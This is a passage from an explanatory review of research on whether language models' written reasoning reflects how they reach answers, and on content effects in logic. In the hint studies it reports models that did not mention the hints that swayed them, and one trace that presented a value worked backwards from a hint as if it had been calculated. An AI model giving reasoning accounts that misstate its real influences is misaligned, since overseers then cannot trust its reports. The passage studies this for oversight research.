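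The experiment also measured what a newly trained copy could learn from the traces, which is only indirect evidence of what the original model relied on. The researchers considered paraphrasing each paragraph as the model wrote it, but just asking the model to divide its thoughts into blocks cut its accuracy by 7 per cent, so a drop after paraphrasing would have been hard to interpret. The problems were also all mathematical. A model may be unable to finish a long calculation without its intermediate results, but the small effect of reasoning on writing scores suggests that it can write a reasonable essay about the main street without notes.

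Other models seem to benefit from traces whose content is useless. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on random or corrupted traces. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that these models could perform about as well as models trained on correct traces.

The work on corrupted traces is compatible with the Claude result because the models learned from different material. If the traces in training are unrelated to the problems, a model must learn to find the answer another way, perhaps using the trace only for extra computation. A model trained on good traces can learn to rely on their content. The work on corrupted traces shows that a model can do better with a trace than without one, even if it doesn't use the trace's meaning. Researchers therefore have to check each kind of model and task separately.

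### Changing a step in the trace

Researchers can alter a line of the trace and see whether the answer changes to match. For example, if they changed the line about vans to allow deliveries only after six in the evening, an essay that relied on the trace should recommend evening deliveries.

In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) made changes of this kind to the traces of six open-weight reasoning models on multiple-choice questions. They used 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA dataset and 88 simpler questions about world facts from the MMLU dataset.

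The researchers first inserted a misleading step near the beginning, middle or end of a model's reasoning trace. Some steps relabelled the options, so that the option the model had called A became B. Others introduced a mistake into the option the model had chosen. The model could respond consistently by pointing out the error and keeping its original conclusion, or by accepting the step and changing its conclusion to match. For example, if it accepted the new labels but still concluded that the answer was A, the response counted as unfaithful.

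The six models responded consistently between 46 and 58 per cent of the time on GPQA, and between 49 and 68 per cent on MMLU. They usually did better when the misleading step read like a second thought than when it continued the argument. On GPQA with relabelled options, the model QwQ-32B scored 69 per cent for second thoughts and 40 per cent for continuations. Xiong and colleagues suggest that second thoughts prompt the model to re-evaluate its reasoning, while it may pass over an ordinary step. Phrases such as "wait" can be a habit picked up from training data, but they may also affect what the model does next.

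The researchers then changed only the conclusion of the trace. In some cases they added a bare statement that a different answer was correct, and in others GPT-4o-mini wrote a plausible justification for it. They measured how often the model's final answer matched the new conclusion. The table gives the average percentages on both tests for three models built on the same base model.

| Model | Consistent after a misleading step (GPQA / MMLU) | Matched the changed conclusion (GPQA / MMLU) |
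|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.8 / 68.0 | 40.8 / 81.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 55.9 / 68.2 | 29.9 / 49.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 58.1 / 65.6 | 19.5 / 13.4 |

The fairest comparison is between R1-Distill and Skywork-OR1, because Skywork-OR1 is R1-Distill after further reinforcement learning. The extra training hardly changed how the model dealt with misleading steps, but made it much less likely to adopt the changed conclusion.

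By the study's definition, ignoring changed conclusions made Skywork-OR1 less faithful, though Xiong and colleagues accept that this is not always a failure. A student whose working leads to B should write B, even after finding "the answer is C" at the bottom of the page. A model that ignores a changed conclusion may be relying on the reasoning before it or may have worked out the answer without the trace, and the measure does not distinguish between these possibilities.

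The models also went on reasoning after the trace had ended. Xiong and colleagues compared the answers that models gave immediately with those they gave after writing an explanation for the user. On GPQA, writing the explanation changed roughly 30 per cent or more of the answers from every model except QwQ. QwQ's answers sometimes changed too. For a question about people in Tunisia, the altered trace ended with the answer 39 per cent. QwQ gave that answer when it had to respond immediately, but when it wrote an explanation first, it rejected 39 per cent as inconsistent with the data and chose 24 per cent. Human writers can also depart from their notes when they write an essay, and the new version isn't necessarily worse.

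### When the test changes the reasoning

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, presents evidence that researchers could wrongly conclude that a model doesn't use its written reasoning. Suppose a colleague secretly alters a figure in a writer's notes, and the writer notices that it looks wrong and recalls the right figure from memory. This wouldn't show that the writer never uses the notes.

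One study examined how GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, adds three-digit numbers. In its written reasoning for 111 + 435, the model added 400, then 30, then 5. The researchers changed a digit partway through, so that 511 + 30 became 611 + 30, and checked whether the model wrote 641 or 541 next. Across five kinds of step, it followed the altered number 39.3 per cent of the time on average. Even when it only had to copy out a finished sum that the researchers had altered, it gave the original answer about half the time.

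Kang and colleagues also let the model continue freely after the change. They labelled 60 of the resulting traces themselves and had another model label all 3,072.

| What the model did | Example | Labelled by people | Labelled by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the error openly | Questions 112 + 100 = 812 and changes it to 212 | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Followed the error to a wrong answer | Uses 822 in place of 422 and answers 827 | 3.3% | 11.7% |
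| Added a step that made the error fit | Turns 252 + 175 into 252 + 500 − 325 | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Gave the right answer regardless | Works its way to 601, then answers 901 | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In the last two rows, the model appears to be justifying an answer it already had. Adding 500 and subtracting 325 is an odd way to add 175, unless the model had to explain a stray 500. The corrections in the first row are harder to interpret, because the model may have found the error by redoing the addition, or it may have noticed that the altered step didn't lead to a total it had already worked out.

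Kang and colleagues also examined how the model's attention responded to an altered step. They recorded its attention patterns on unaltered sums, then forced it to use those patterns on a sum with an altered number. At the step they studied most closely, the model followed the altered number 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 21.1 per cent when its attention was free to adjust. When forced to use patterns from other altered sums, it did so only 14.7 per cent of the time, so holding attention fixed did not alone cause the increase.

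The model had apparently detected a problem and shifted its attention away from the altered number, so it may still rely on that number in normal use. Results from changing the model's internal activity fit this explanation. Changes in layers 5 to 19 usually had the expected effect, while changes in earlier layers did not, perhaps because later layers could still compensate.

This is a serious problem for testing a trace by deleting a line and checking whether the output changes. If the essay stayed the same without the line about vans, the model might have ignored the line, or it might have used the line when it was there and worked out the exemption again when it was not. Barez and colleagues similarly point out that a model might find the square root of 144 both by remembering that 12 × 12 = 144 and by calculating it, so that blocking one route leaves the answer unchanged.

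The 73.3 per cent figure doesn't reliably measure how much the model normally relies on its trace either, because forcing a model to use attention patterns from other sums is also artificial. The sums were easy enough that the model may have been able to solve them without its trace, and most other steps showed a weaker effect. Kang and colleagues expect the same problem in harder tasks, because the individual steps can still be easy, but they did not test this. Altering a step is much more informative when the answer changes, which is still good evidence that the model can use its trace, than when the answer stays the same.

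### Hints that the trace leaves out

Researchers can also change the question instead of the reasoning trace. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts containing example questions whose correct option was always in the same position. On new questions, the models often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. Their written reasoning supported the chosen option without any mention of the pattern.

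These were not reasoning models in the current sense. Chen and co-authors (2025) ran similar tests on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, adding hints to the question such as a statement that the answer was C. When a hint changed the answer, Claude acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model itself in an earlier conversation, and others to a supposed answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning trace openly relied on the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters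 a model used for each token explained little of this variation.

These figures are higher than the earlier ones, but models have not necessarily become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in this study, almost twice its 2025 score. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Comparisons within the study are more reliable, and they show that the newer DeepSeek and Qwen models scored higher than the older ones.

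How often models acknowledged a hint also depended heavily on its type. They acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key in 79.4 per cent of cases, the professor's opinion in 53.9 per cent and their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5 per cent. Young suggests that training may encourage models to comment on ethical violations. The need to report deferring to an expert is less obvious.

The definition of acknowledgment matters almost as much. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent only unclear cases to a panel of models, gave 82.6 per cent overall. For the professor's opinion it gave 97.3 per cent, compared with Sonnet's 53.9. A trace might contain a mention that the professor favours C, then a statement that the model will work through the question independently, and then reasons for C. A keyword search counts this as acknowledgment, but a judge might reasonably count it as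 a denial of the professor's influence.

By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the models' traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of their answers to users. In this respect a trace resembles a writer's notes, which usually contain things that never reach the essay. The trace is also a better place than the answer to look for what influenced a model.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a question about the main street mentions that a traffic engineer opposes closing it. This might lead a model to look harder for practical problems and find that fire engines could not get through. A trace that discussed the fire engines but not the engineer would omit what prompted the search, but it would be too harsh to score it as simply unfaithful, because it would still give the reason that decided the answer.

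The objection doesn't cover every case, because some traces misdescribe the reasoning as well as leaving out its cause. Barez and colleagues discuss an example from Lindsey and colleagues in which a trigonometry question came with the hint that the answer was 4. The model presented 0.8 as the calculated value of a cosine and used it to reach 4. An examination of its internal activity showed that it had instead chosen 0.8 by working backwards from the hint.

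The hint tests have other limits. They use multiple-choice questions, where a single letter can settle the answer, while an essay can be shaped by many considerations without any one of them deciding it. The tests also check only whether the trace mentions the hint that the researchers planted. A trace could mention the hint but leave out something else, or omit the hint but still might describe the rest of the reasoning accurately.

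### Whether a trace can explain an answer

Barez and colleagues draw the strongest practical conclusion from this evidence, namely that nobody should treat a trace as an explanation of a model's answer without checking it by other means. An earlier version of their paper had circulated in 2025, and Zaman and Srivastava were replying to that version. They set four conditions for a faithful trace:

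- **Causal relevance:** each step makes a difference to the conclusion.
- **Causal dependence:** the conclusion depends on the stated reasoning, rather than on some other consideration.
- **Completeness:** the trace includes everything that was causally important, though not every detail of the computation.
- **Soundness:** the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic.

Soundness is an odd requirement, because if a model reasons badly, a faithful record of its reasoning ought to contain the mistakes. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the condition isn't strict, yet they then call all four conditions jointly necessary. The other three are reasonable to expect of an explanation.

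They argue that real traces often violate these conditions, even when no one has planted a hint. For example, a trace may give the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct length, 13, when adding up the sides, without noting the change. The final answer is right but does not follow from the written steps. Such gaps may be hard to avoid because a transformer does many calculations in parallel, some of them redundant, while a trace is a single sequence of words and can describe only some of them.

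Barez and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that mentioned chains of thought. By its count, 21.7 per cent made claims that depended on the chain of thought accurately describing a model's computation. Among 35 papers on medicine, 14 did so. The overall share is approximate, because when people rated a sample of 100 papers on the same five-level scale, they came within one level of GPT-4o's rating only 80 per cent of the time.

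The main counterargument is that some problems are too long for a model to solve without writing, so on those problems the trace helps produce the answer and can't be merely an explanation written afterwards. Barez and colleagues accept that this can happen and conclude that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task. The paraphrase experiment supports the counterargument for mathematics. But a trace can contain results needed for the answer and still be incomplete, because it can omit a hint or include a mistake that the model corrects without writing the correction.

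*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) proposes that researchers look for reasoning mainly in a model's internal states and treat the written reasoning as a partial report of them. Wang compares this view with the rival views that the reasoning takes place in the written words and that most of the benefit comes from extra computation of any kind.

Wang tested methods that alter the trace, methods that alter internal states and methods that add computation, while keeping the total cost about equal. Each approach did best somewhere:

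- On school-level mathematical word problems, altering internal states did best, by 1.9 percentage points.
- On questions that required the model to follow a written plan for finding information, altering the trace did best, by 2.3 points.
- On competition mathematics, adding computation did best, by 3.4 points.
- On programming problems, there was no clear winner.

These results are more moderate than the paper's title suggests, and Wang presents the importance of internal states as a default assumption for ordinary tasks, not a universal truth. The differences are small, and the second result partly follows from the task's design, which forced the model to use its written plan. The result for competition mathematics is consistent with the poor performance of models that counted to 3,000, because Wang's extra tokens contained actual attempts at the problem. His methods for adding computation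 included sampling several solutions and searching among possible ones.

The contrast between internal states and written words is also not sharp, because a model's internal states on the tenth line of a trace depend on the first nine lines. Similarly, a person doing long division does not write down most of the mental work, but a wrong digit on the paper will usually make the answer wrong.

### People explaining their own choices

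People also leave influences out when they explain themselves. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often give plausible but inaccurate accounts of why they did something. In one of their studies, people compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked for their reasons, they did not mention the pair's position. Turpin and co-authors found something similar when they arranged the options in a model's prompt.

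In studies of choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants missed most of the swaps and explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising features that only the rejected face had.

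Barez and colleagues describe studies of patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated. The hemisphere that controls language would explain actions started by the other, although it had no access to the real cause. They speculatively compare this to language models, whose written reasoning also presents many parallel processes as a single story.

Arithmetic provides a closer comparison. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku ran several calculations at once to add 36 and 59, one of which estimated the total. When they asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. Kang and colleagues point out that people do something similar. Someone who has to show their working for 4 + 7 probably remembers that the answer is 11 and then writes steps to justify it. For 204 + 597, the written steps probably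 produce the answer as well as justify it.

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people reason largely to persuade others and to evaluate others' arguments. On this view, looking for reasons to support an opinion one already holds is a normal use of reasoning, and many people write opinion pieces this way. A model that uses its trace to defend a conclusion it had already reached might therefore be behaving much like a person. But Mercier and Sperber also emphasise that people can be good judges of reasons, especially other people's. A writer who began with a firm opinion about the main street may still give it up when a shopkeeper points out a flaw, and a model would have to do the same to resemble a human writer closely.

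The comparison with confabulation is imperfect because the people in these experiments explained their choices after making them, so the explanations could not have affected the choices. A model writes its trace before its answer, so the trace can affect the answer. Human confabulation is therefore closer to Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 than to a trace. The better human counterpart to a trace is thinking aloud, which is also incomplete but happens while the person is still working on the problem.

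Some people therefore ask whether it is fair to demand faithfulness from models when people so often fall short of it. Barez and colleagues defend the stricter standard partly by arguing that important human decisions rarely rest on the decision-maker's word alone. A doctor's account of a diagnosis, for example, can be checked against test results and records, but many of the papers they examined used a model's trace without any such check. They add that researchers can examine a model's internal activity in ways that would be unacceptable with a person.

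Models are also easier than people to test through their behaviour. A researcher can give a model the same question with and without a hint as many times as necessary, and each attempt starts afresh. A person will remember a question they have already answered, so psychologists usually have to compare different groups of people. Those comparisons can show that position affects choices in general, but seldom that it decided any particular choice.

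## Reasoning from meaning and reasoning from form

Even when a model relies on its written steps, it may move from one to the next because the words often appear together, whether or not the step is sound. Researchers test for this by changing an argument's subject while keeping its form. The first two arguments below are slightly adapted from *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024). The third has the same form but uses invented words.

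| Conclusion | Argument |
|---|---|
| Believable | All students read. Some people who read write essays. So some students write essays. |
| Hard to believe | All students read. Some people who read are professors. So some students are professors. |
| Neither | All glips are norbs. Some norbs are trals. So some glips are trals. |

None of these conclusions follows from its premises. In the first argument, for instance, the readers who write essays might all be non-students. The mistake is easy to miss there because the conclusion is true, and easier to spot in the second because the conclusion is odd. In the third, knowledge of the world doesn't help either way.

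A content effect is a change in accuracy caused by what an argument is about, while its form stays the same. A well-known example is belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. In an experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 per cent of the time.

### Replacing words with symbols

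An influential early claim was that language models reason only from meaning. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners*, suggested that models use associations between meaningful words to build what only looks like a chain of logic. They said that people, by contrast, usually solve complex logic problems by reasoning with symbols.

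Tang and colleagues' main test used family trees. A model received facts about who was whose parent and rules for working out other relations. One rule was that if x is y's sister and y is z's mother, then x is z's aunt. In the symbolic version, they replaced the relation names with "r1", "r2" and so on, so that the model could no longer use what it had learned about families.

In the deduction task, the model judged whether a new statement was true. In the induction task, it worked out a rule from examples, and in the abduction task, it chose the facts and the rule that explained an observation. The table gives GPT-4's scores when it reasoned step by step.

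| Task | With family words | With symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 91.1% | 67.6% |
| Induction | 53.9% | 8.9% |
| Abduction | 69.2% | 44.2% |

Guessing would give about 50 per cent in deduction, so GPT-4 lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The rules made little difference when it had the family words. In a related comparison, it scored 90.0 per cent with the rules and 90.4 per cent without them.

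These results show that GPT-4 used its knowledge of families, but not that it was unable to follow rules. The family words gave it a second way to reach the answer, and any reasoner should score lower without them. Tang and colleagues also shuffled the names of the relations so that the rules contradicted common sense, for example by calling a brother a sister. GPT-4 still scored 73.4 per cent in deduction, so it must have followed the strange rules at least some of the time.

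Replacing words with symbols made little difference when the words didn't help solve the problem. In another set of problems, with facts such as "The cow needs the bear", ChatGPT scored 69.0 per cent on the easiest problems with the original words and 69.1 per cent when codes replaced the animals and their qualities. *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024) reports something similar for 29 models. The models judged arguments about who was at a wedding and arguments of the same form about whether "the flugel was blimmed". Their rates of accepting each form of argument with ordinary words and with invented words were strongly correlated, at 0.85. The models were evidently responding largely to the form, though their accuracy could still have differed somewhat between the two versions.

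### Errors that people make too

Tang and colleagues did not give their logic problems to people, so they could not check whether people reason from symbols any more reliably. Lampinen and colleagues tested both people and models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM 2, on three tasks:

- **Simple inferences.** Participants completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". The logical ending was that seas are smaller than puddles, and the believable one was that seas are bigger.
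- **Syllogisms.** Participants judged whether arguments like the one about students were valid.
- **The Wason selection task.** Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on its back. The answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose D and 3.

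The simple inferences caused few mistakes, whatever their content. On syllogisms, people and all the models did better when the believable answer was also the logical one. Most of the models were sensitive to the logic as well, although Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 model relied mainly on content. The syllogisms that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models.

People find the Wason task easier when the rule is realistic. If the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, for example, many more people see that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. But in the study by Lampinen and colleagues, people did no better than chance overall. The slowest 15 per cent, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance only when the rule was realistic. The five models also did better with realistic rules, though the advantage was only marginally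 significant for two of them. When the researchers prompted a strong model to reason step by step, it became fairly accurate even with arbitrary rules.

Newer models no longer struggle with this task as much as people do. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports that, on a modified version in English, Gemini scored 100 per cent, Claude 98.3, ChatGPT 84.9 and people 19.0. In Russian, however, ChatGPT scored only 45.3 per cent, slightly below the human score of 49.1. The original puzzle is famous, so the models may have learned how to solve it from explanations in their training text.

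### Copying and convergence

A correct answer reveals little about how someone reached it, because every sound method gives the same answer. But there are many ways to be wrong, so two students who make the same unusual mistakes may well have used the same method, though one may also have copied from the other.

Models could have copied their errors too, because they learn from text written by people with belief bias. Lampinen and colleagues consider both this explanation and another, that models and people develop the bias separately for similar reasons. Most of what people write is believable, so expecting believable conclusions helps a model predict text. People mostly reason about familiar situations, where their beliefs usually lead them to the right answer. If this second explanation is correct, belief bias is a stronger sign that models and people are alike, because both would have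 developed it in response to a similar problem.

The Wason results provide some evidence against simple copying. A model that copied people should often choose D and 3, but models made this mistake less often than people did. They were more likely to choose a card to which the rule did not apply, such as F. This evidence is not very strong, because scoring the answers differently made the models' errors look more human in some cases.

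Experiments on training could separate the explanations better. For example, researchers could remove faulty arguments from a set of texts about the ordinary world and train a model on the rest. If the model still showed belief bias, it could not simply have copied the bias from those arguments. Lampinen and colleagues recommend altering training data in ways like this, but they did not do so.

### When a sum looks like a question

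The familiar meanings of words can also interfere with models' arithmetic. In *Semantic Deception*, de Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) gave models addition problems in which ordinary words stood for the digits and signs. In one problem, "what" meant 3, "is" meant 4 and "France" meant plus, so "what is the capital of France, answer in one word" meant 34,825 + 6,071. The correct answer was 40,896 rather than "Paris".

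The researchers used the same five additions throughout and changed only what the symbols spelled. They ran each version ten times. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model got the sum right.

| What the symbols spelled | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless letters | 94 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Unrelated words | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| A statement | 82 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
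| A request for a longer text | 60 | 100 | 94 | 60 |
| A request for a short answer | 40 | 94 | 88 | 40 |

Most of the wrong answers were failed attempts at the sum. In runs with requests for a short answer, R1 answered the request instead of doing the sum 10 per cent of the time, and o1 did so 6 per cent of the time. Irrelevant meanings can therefore disrupt a calculation that a model can otherwise do, even when the model recognises that it should calculate.

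From this, de Leeuw and colleagues conclude that language models have no genuine ability to reason. That is hard to reconcile with o1 getting every sum right until the last row. Some of the requests gave the model conflicting instructions, such as one to translate the previous text into French and "do nothing else". Five sums are a small sample, and GPT-4o and R1 have identical scores in four of the five rows, which could be a reporting error. All four models are well behind today's best.

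The researchers did not test people, who can have similar trouble. In the Stroop task, people take longer to name the colour of the ink when the word spells a different colour. This delay does not mean that they can't recognise colours.

### What people understand by "if"

If models simply relied on meaning more than people do, they should be good at working out what someone means by "if". In introductory logic, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. Everyday speakers usually mean more. Someone who hears "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" will assume they won't get the money if they don't mow it. But "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven", which linguists call a biscuit conditional, means that there is pizza either way. Both examples have the form "if p, then q", so a listener has to use the content to tell them apart.

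Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 25 models and 313 people short scenes containing conditional sentences. They used Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish, with a separate group of people for each language. In one scene, Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, but nobody has mowed it. The question was whether, based on what Mary said, Paul got the money. The researchers expected the answer "no" here, but "yes" to a similar question about whether there was pizza for someone who wasn't hungry.

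People gave the expected answer more than 88 per cent of the time for ordinary conditionals and 57 per cent of the time for biscuit conditionals. Models gave it much less often. Twelve of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, closely followed the definition from introductory logic. Eight others treated every conditional as if it meant "only if". One of these, Llama 3.3, gave the expected answer for 97 per cent of ordinary conditionals but only 17 per cent of biscuit conditionals. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

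This is almost the reverse of the contrast Tang and colleagues drew. On these questions, most models applied one reading to every sentence of the same form, while people used the content to choose between readings.

The study's main weakness is that it scores the conversational reading as correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer for only 11 per cent of ordinary conditionals and 3 per cent of biscuit ones, so it presumably usually replied that the information did not settle the question. That reply is defensible, because Paul might have earned €50 by cooking dinner. Even a "no" is ambiguous, because it may just mean that Mary's words don't show that Paul got the money. People gave the expected answer to biscuit conditionals only slightly more than half the time, so there was no single human reading for models to match.

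The definition of "if" from introductory logic is not a good standard either. Holliday and colleagues point out that nearly all philosophers, linguists and logicians reject it as an account of the ordinary word. Under that definition, "No student will fail if she studies hard" would imply that every student will study hard. A model that follows the definition strictly may therefore reason consistently but badly.

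### Soup, stew and a stove

Using content can also lead people to the wrong answer. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) argue that people and models reason about everyday situations through the same kind of pattern matching. On their view, a situation as a whole prompts a response, and even irrelevant details affect that response.

In one study, 142 people and 46 models were given short scenes with two possible endings. In one scene, a painting is north of Ali, who then turns around. The painting is still to the north, but people often got this wrong, though they did slightly better when a city was to the north instead. In another, a drink or dish is on the table when Ali turns on the stove, and participants decide whether the drink or dish gets warmer or colder. 79 per cent of people correctly chose "colder" when it was coffee, but fewer than 1 per cent did when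 it was stew.

People answered 71 per cent of the main set of questions correctly. Their accuracy across the different kinds of question had a correlation of 0.89 with the scores of Gemma-4-12B, the model that resembled them most. A second group of people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, so inattention is unlikely to explain most of the errors.

To investigate the cause, Studdiford and Lupyan examined the attention heads in Gemma and other models. They measured how much each head's effect on the answer depended on changes that ought to matter, such as north becoming south, and on changes that ought not to, such as a painting becoming a mountain. Switching off the heads most sensitive to irrelevant content quickly made the models' answers less like people's. Switching off the heads most sensitive to the problem's structure had less effect than switching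 off heads at random.

This is good evidence that sensitivity to content makes these models resemble people, but the result partly follows from what the researchers measured. People's answers about coffee and stew were very different, so a model that could not distinguish the two could not have matched them. The evidence about mechanisms also comes only from models. Researchers could not switch off the corresponding processes in their participants, so the claim that people share the mechanism rests on similar behaviour.

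The instructions also told the models to reply with nothing but their choice, so the experiments on attention heads concern quick answers without a reasoning trace. The most accurate models avoided mistakes that people often made, so they resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.2 87 per cent. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that these models may have learned to form abstractions better suited to each task, but they could not examine the models' internal workings.

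The answer about the stew may not be a mistake. A story that mentions a stew and then a stove suggests that someone is about to heat the stew, and a reader who assumes this is filling in what the story leaves out. People do the same when they assume that Paul gets no money for an unmown lawn. Morosi and colleagues scored that kind of assumption as correct, while Studdiford and Lupyan scored it as an error.

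### Carrying meaning over to new symbols

Researchers can ask people and models to express a familiar meaning in unfamiliar symbols, instead of removing the meaning from a problem. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues did this with 194 people, mostly undergraduates, and several models in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024). In one puzzle, a square is "C C C", a rectangle is "c c c" and a circle is "C C", and participants must work out what an oval is. The expected answer is "c c", because the stretched version of each shape has small letters.

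Other puzzles depended on what the words meant as well as how they were related. In one, a horse is represented by four asterisks, an ant by six exclamation marks and a chicken by two exclamation marks. The number of symbols is the number of legs, and asterisks are for mammals, so a human should be two asterisks. To solve this, a model has to pick out the two relevant facts from what it has learned about animals and apply them in a new way. The symbols alone aren't enough, and the model can't rely on a learned association between horses and asterisks because the researchers invented the code.

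Claude 3 Opus did about as well as people on all four kinds of puzzle that required this sort of knowledge. GPT-4 did worse than people when the answer involved a number, perhaps because it was bad at counting. On the shape puzzles and others like them, both models did about as well as people on the standard version, but changes in presentation affected the models more. When Musker and colleagues put the rows in a different order, the models did much worse, while people did about as well as before.

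Irrelevant words caused a similar problem. In some puzzles, the researchers replaced the shapes with unrelated words such as "banana" and "fireplace", although the pattern in the letters was still enough to find the answer. People's success rate fell by about 15 percentage points, Claude 3's by about 50, and GPT-4's by between 40 and 60. Both models could usually complete the letters when there were no words, so they apparently had trouble ignoring irrelevant words. People also did far worse than they did with letters alone when only the last word was out of place, as when "lime" followed three shapes.

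These models are now old, and the newer ones among those that Musker and colleagues tested were closer to people. Their success with the animal puzzles shows that a model can use meaning to find a rule and apply it to something new, rather than only repeating familiar combinations of words.

### Whether reasoning from meaning is genuine reasoning

Logicians call an inference valid if it holds because of words such as "if", "not" and "all", whatever the other words mean. Holliday and colleagues point out that this definition excludes the step from "A is to the left of B" to "B is to the right of A", which depends on what "left" and "right" mean. The step is still a good inference, but if invented words replaced "left" and "right", nobody could tell whether the conclusion followed.

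Most of the argument for closing the main street to cars is similar. Its form alone doesn't justify going from "most of the town's accidents involving pedestrians happen there" to "the town should close the street". A reader has to know that cars injure people, that closing the street would keep cars away from pedestrians, and that preventing injuries is worth some inconvenience. With nonsense words in place of the real ones, the argument might become "most of the zilks happen on the norb, so the town should plag the norb". People could not judge this argument either, but that would not show that they had never reasoned about traffic.

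Reasoning can therefore depend on meaning and still be genuine. On Valaris's account, people reason by ruling out possible situations, and understanding what the statements mean is part of that process. Accounts that require built-in formal rules are harder to reconcile with content effects, but even on those accounts a system can have a rule and often break it. People show content effects too, so treating these effects as disqualifying would mean that people don't reason either.

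A more useful test is whether a conclusion changes only when relevant content changes. The case for closing the main street should depend on where the accidents happened, not on the street's name. Belief bias is a fault by this test, because whether a conclusion is believable has no bearing on whether it follows from the premises. A model also fails the test if it gets a sum wrong because the digits happen to spell a question.

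Form still matters in an argument that rests mostly on content. If a writer says that the shops will have their stock as long as vans can deliver before ten, and that vans can deliver before ten, they can't then say that the shops will run out without contradicting themselves. The writer can see the contradiction without knowing anything about shops, but needs to know something about them to judge whether the first statement is true.

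## Whether the reasoning carries over to unfamiliar problems

Familiar content can mislead a model, but it can also let the model answer without reasoning. If the training text contains a problem and its solution, a model can write the solution even if it couldn't have worked it out. A correct answer then doesn't show whether the model used inference or pattern completion, but the two should give different results on a new problem. Researchers therefore test for transfer: they check whether a reasoner can take the same kind of step with unfamiliar content.

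### What a fair test needs

It is hard to know which problems are unfamiliar to a model, because companies rarely publish their training data. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) report that models did worse on the 2025 AIME exam than on the 2024 one, although people did better on the 2025 exam. The 2024 problems may have been in the models' training data.

A problem can also be new only on the surface, like a familiar sum with different numbers. Researchers have dealt with this by choosing tasks whose familiarity they can estimate, making the models' training data themselves, and using unsolved problems.

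Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. A model may fail because nobody gave it the rules, because the problem has no solution, or because it reached its output limit, and none of these would show that it can't draw inferences. People also often fail to apply what they know to new problems. In a 1980 experiment by the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, most people who had just read a story containing the key to a new problem did not use it until they got a hint.

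### Decoding a word

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, used a task whose difficulty and familiarity vary separately. In a shift cipher, the writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 3, "CAT" becomes "FDW". To decode it, count back three places from each letter:

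- F → E → D → C
- D → C → B → A
- W → V → U → T

The same rule works for every shift and every word, so someone who applied it perfectly would never make a mistake. Other ways of decoding would go wrong in different places:

- **Error-prone reasoning** gets worse as the number of steps grows. If each step back had a 99 per cent chance of being right, all nine steps for "FDW" would succeed about 91 per cent of the time. With a shift of 12, "CAT" becomes "OMF", which takes 36 steps, and the chance drops to 70 per cent. With a shift of 25 it becomes "BZS", which is easy again, because one step forward does the same as 25 steps back.
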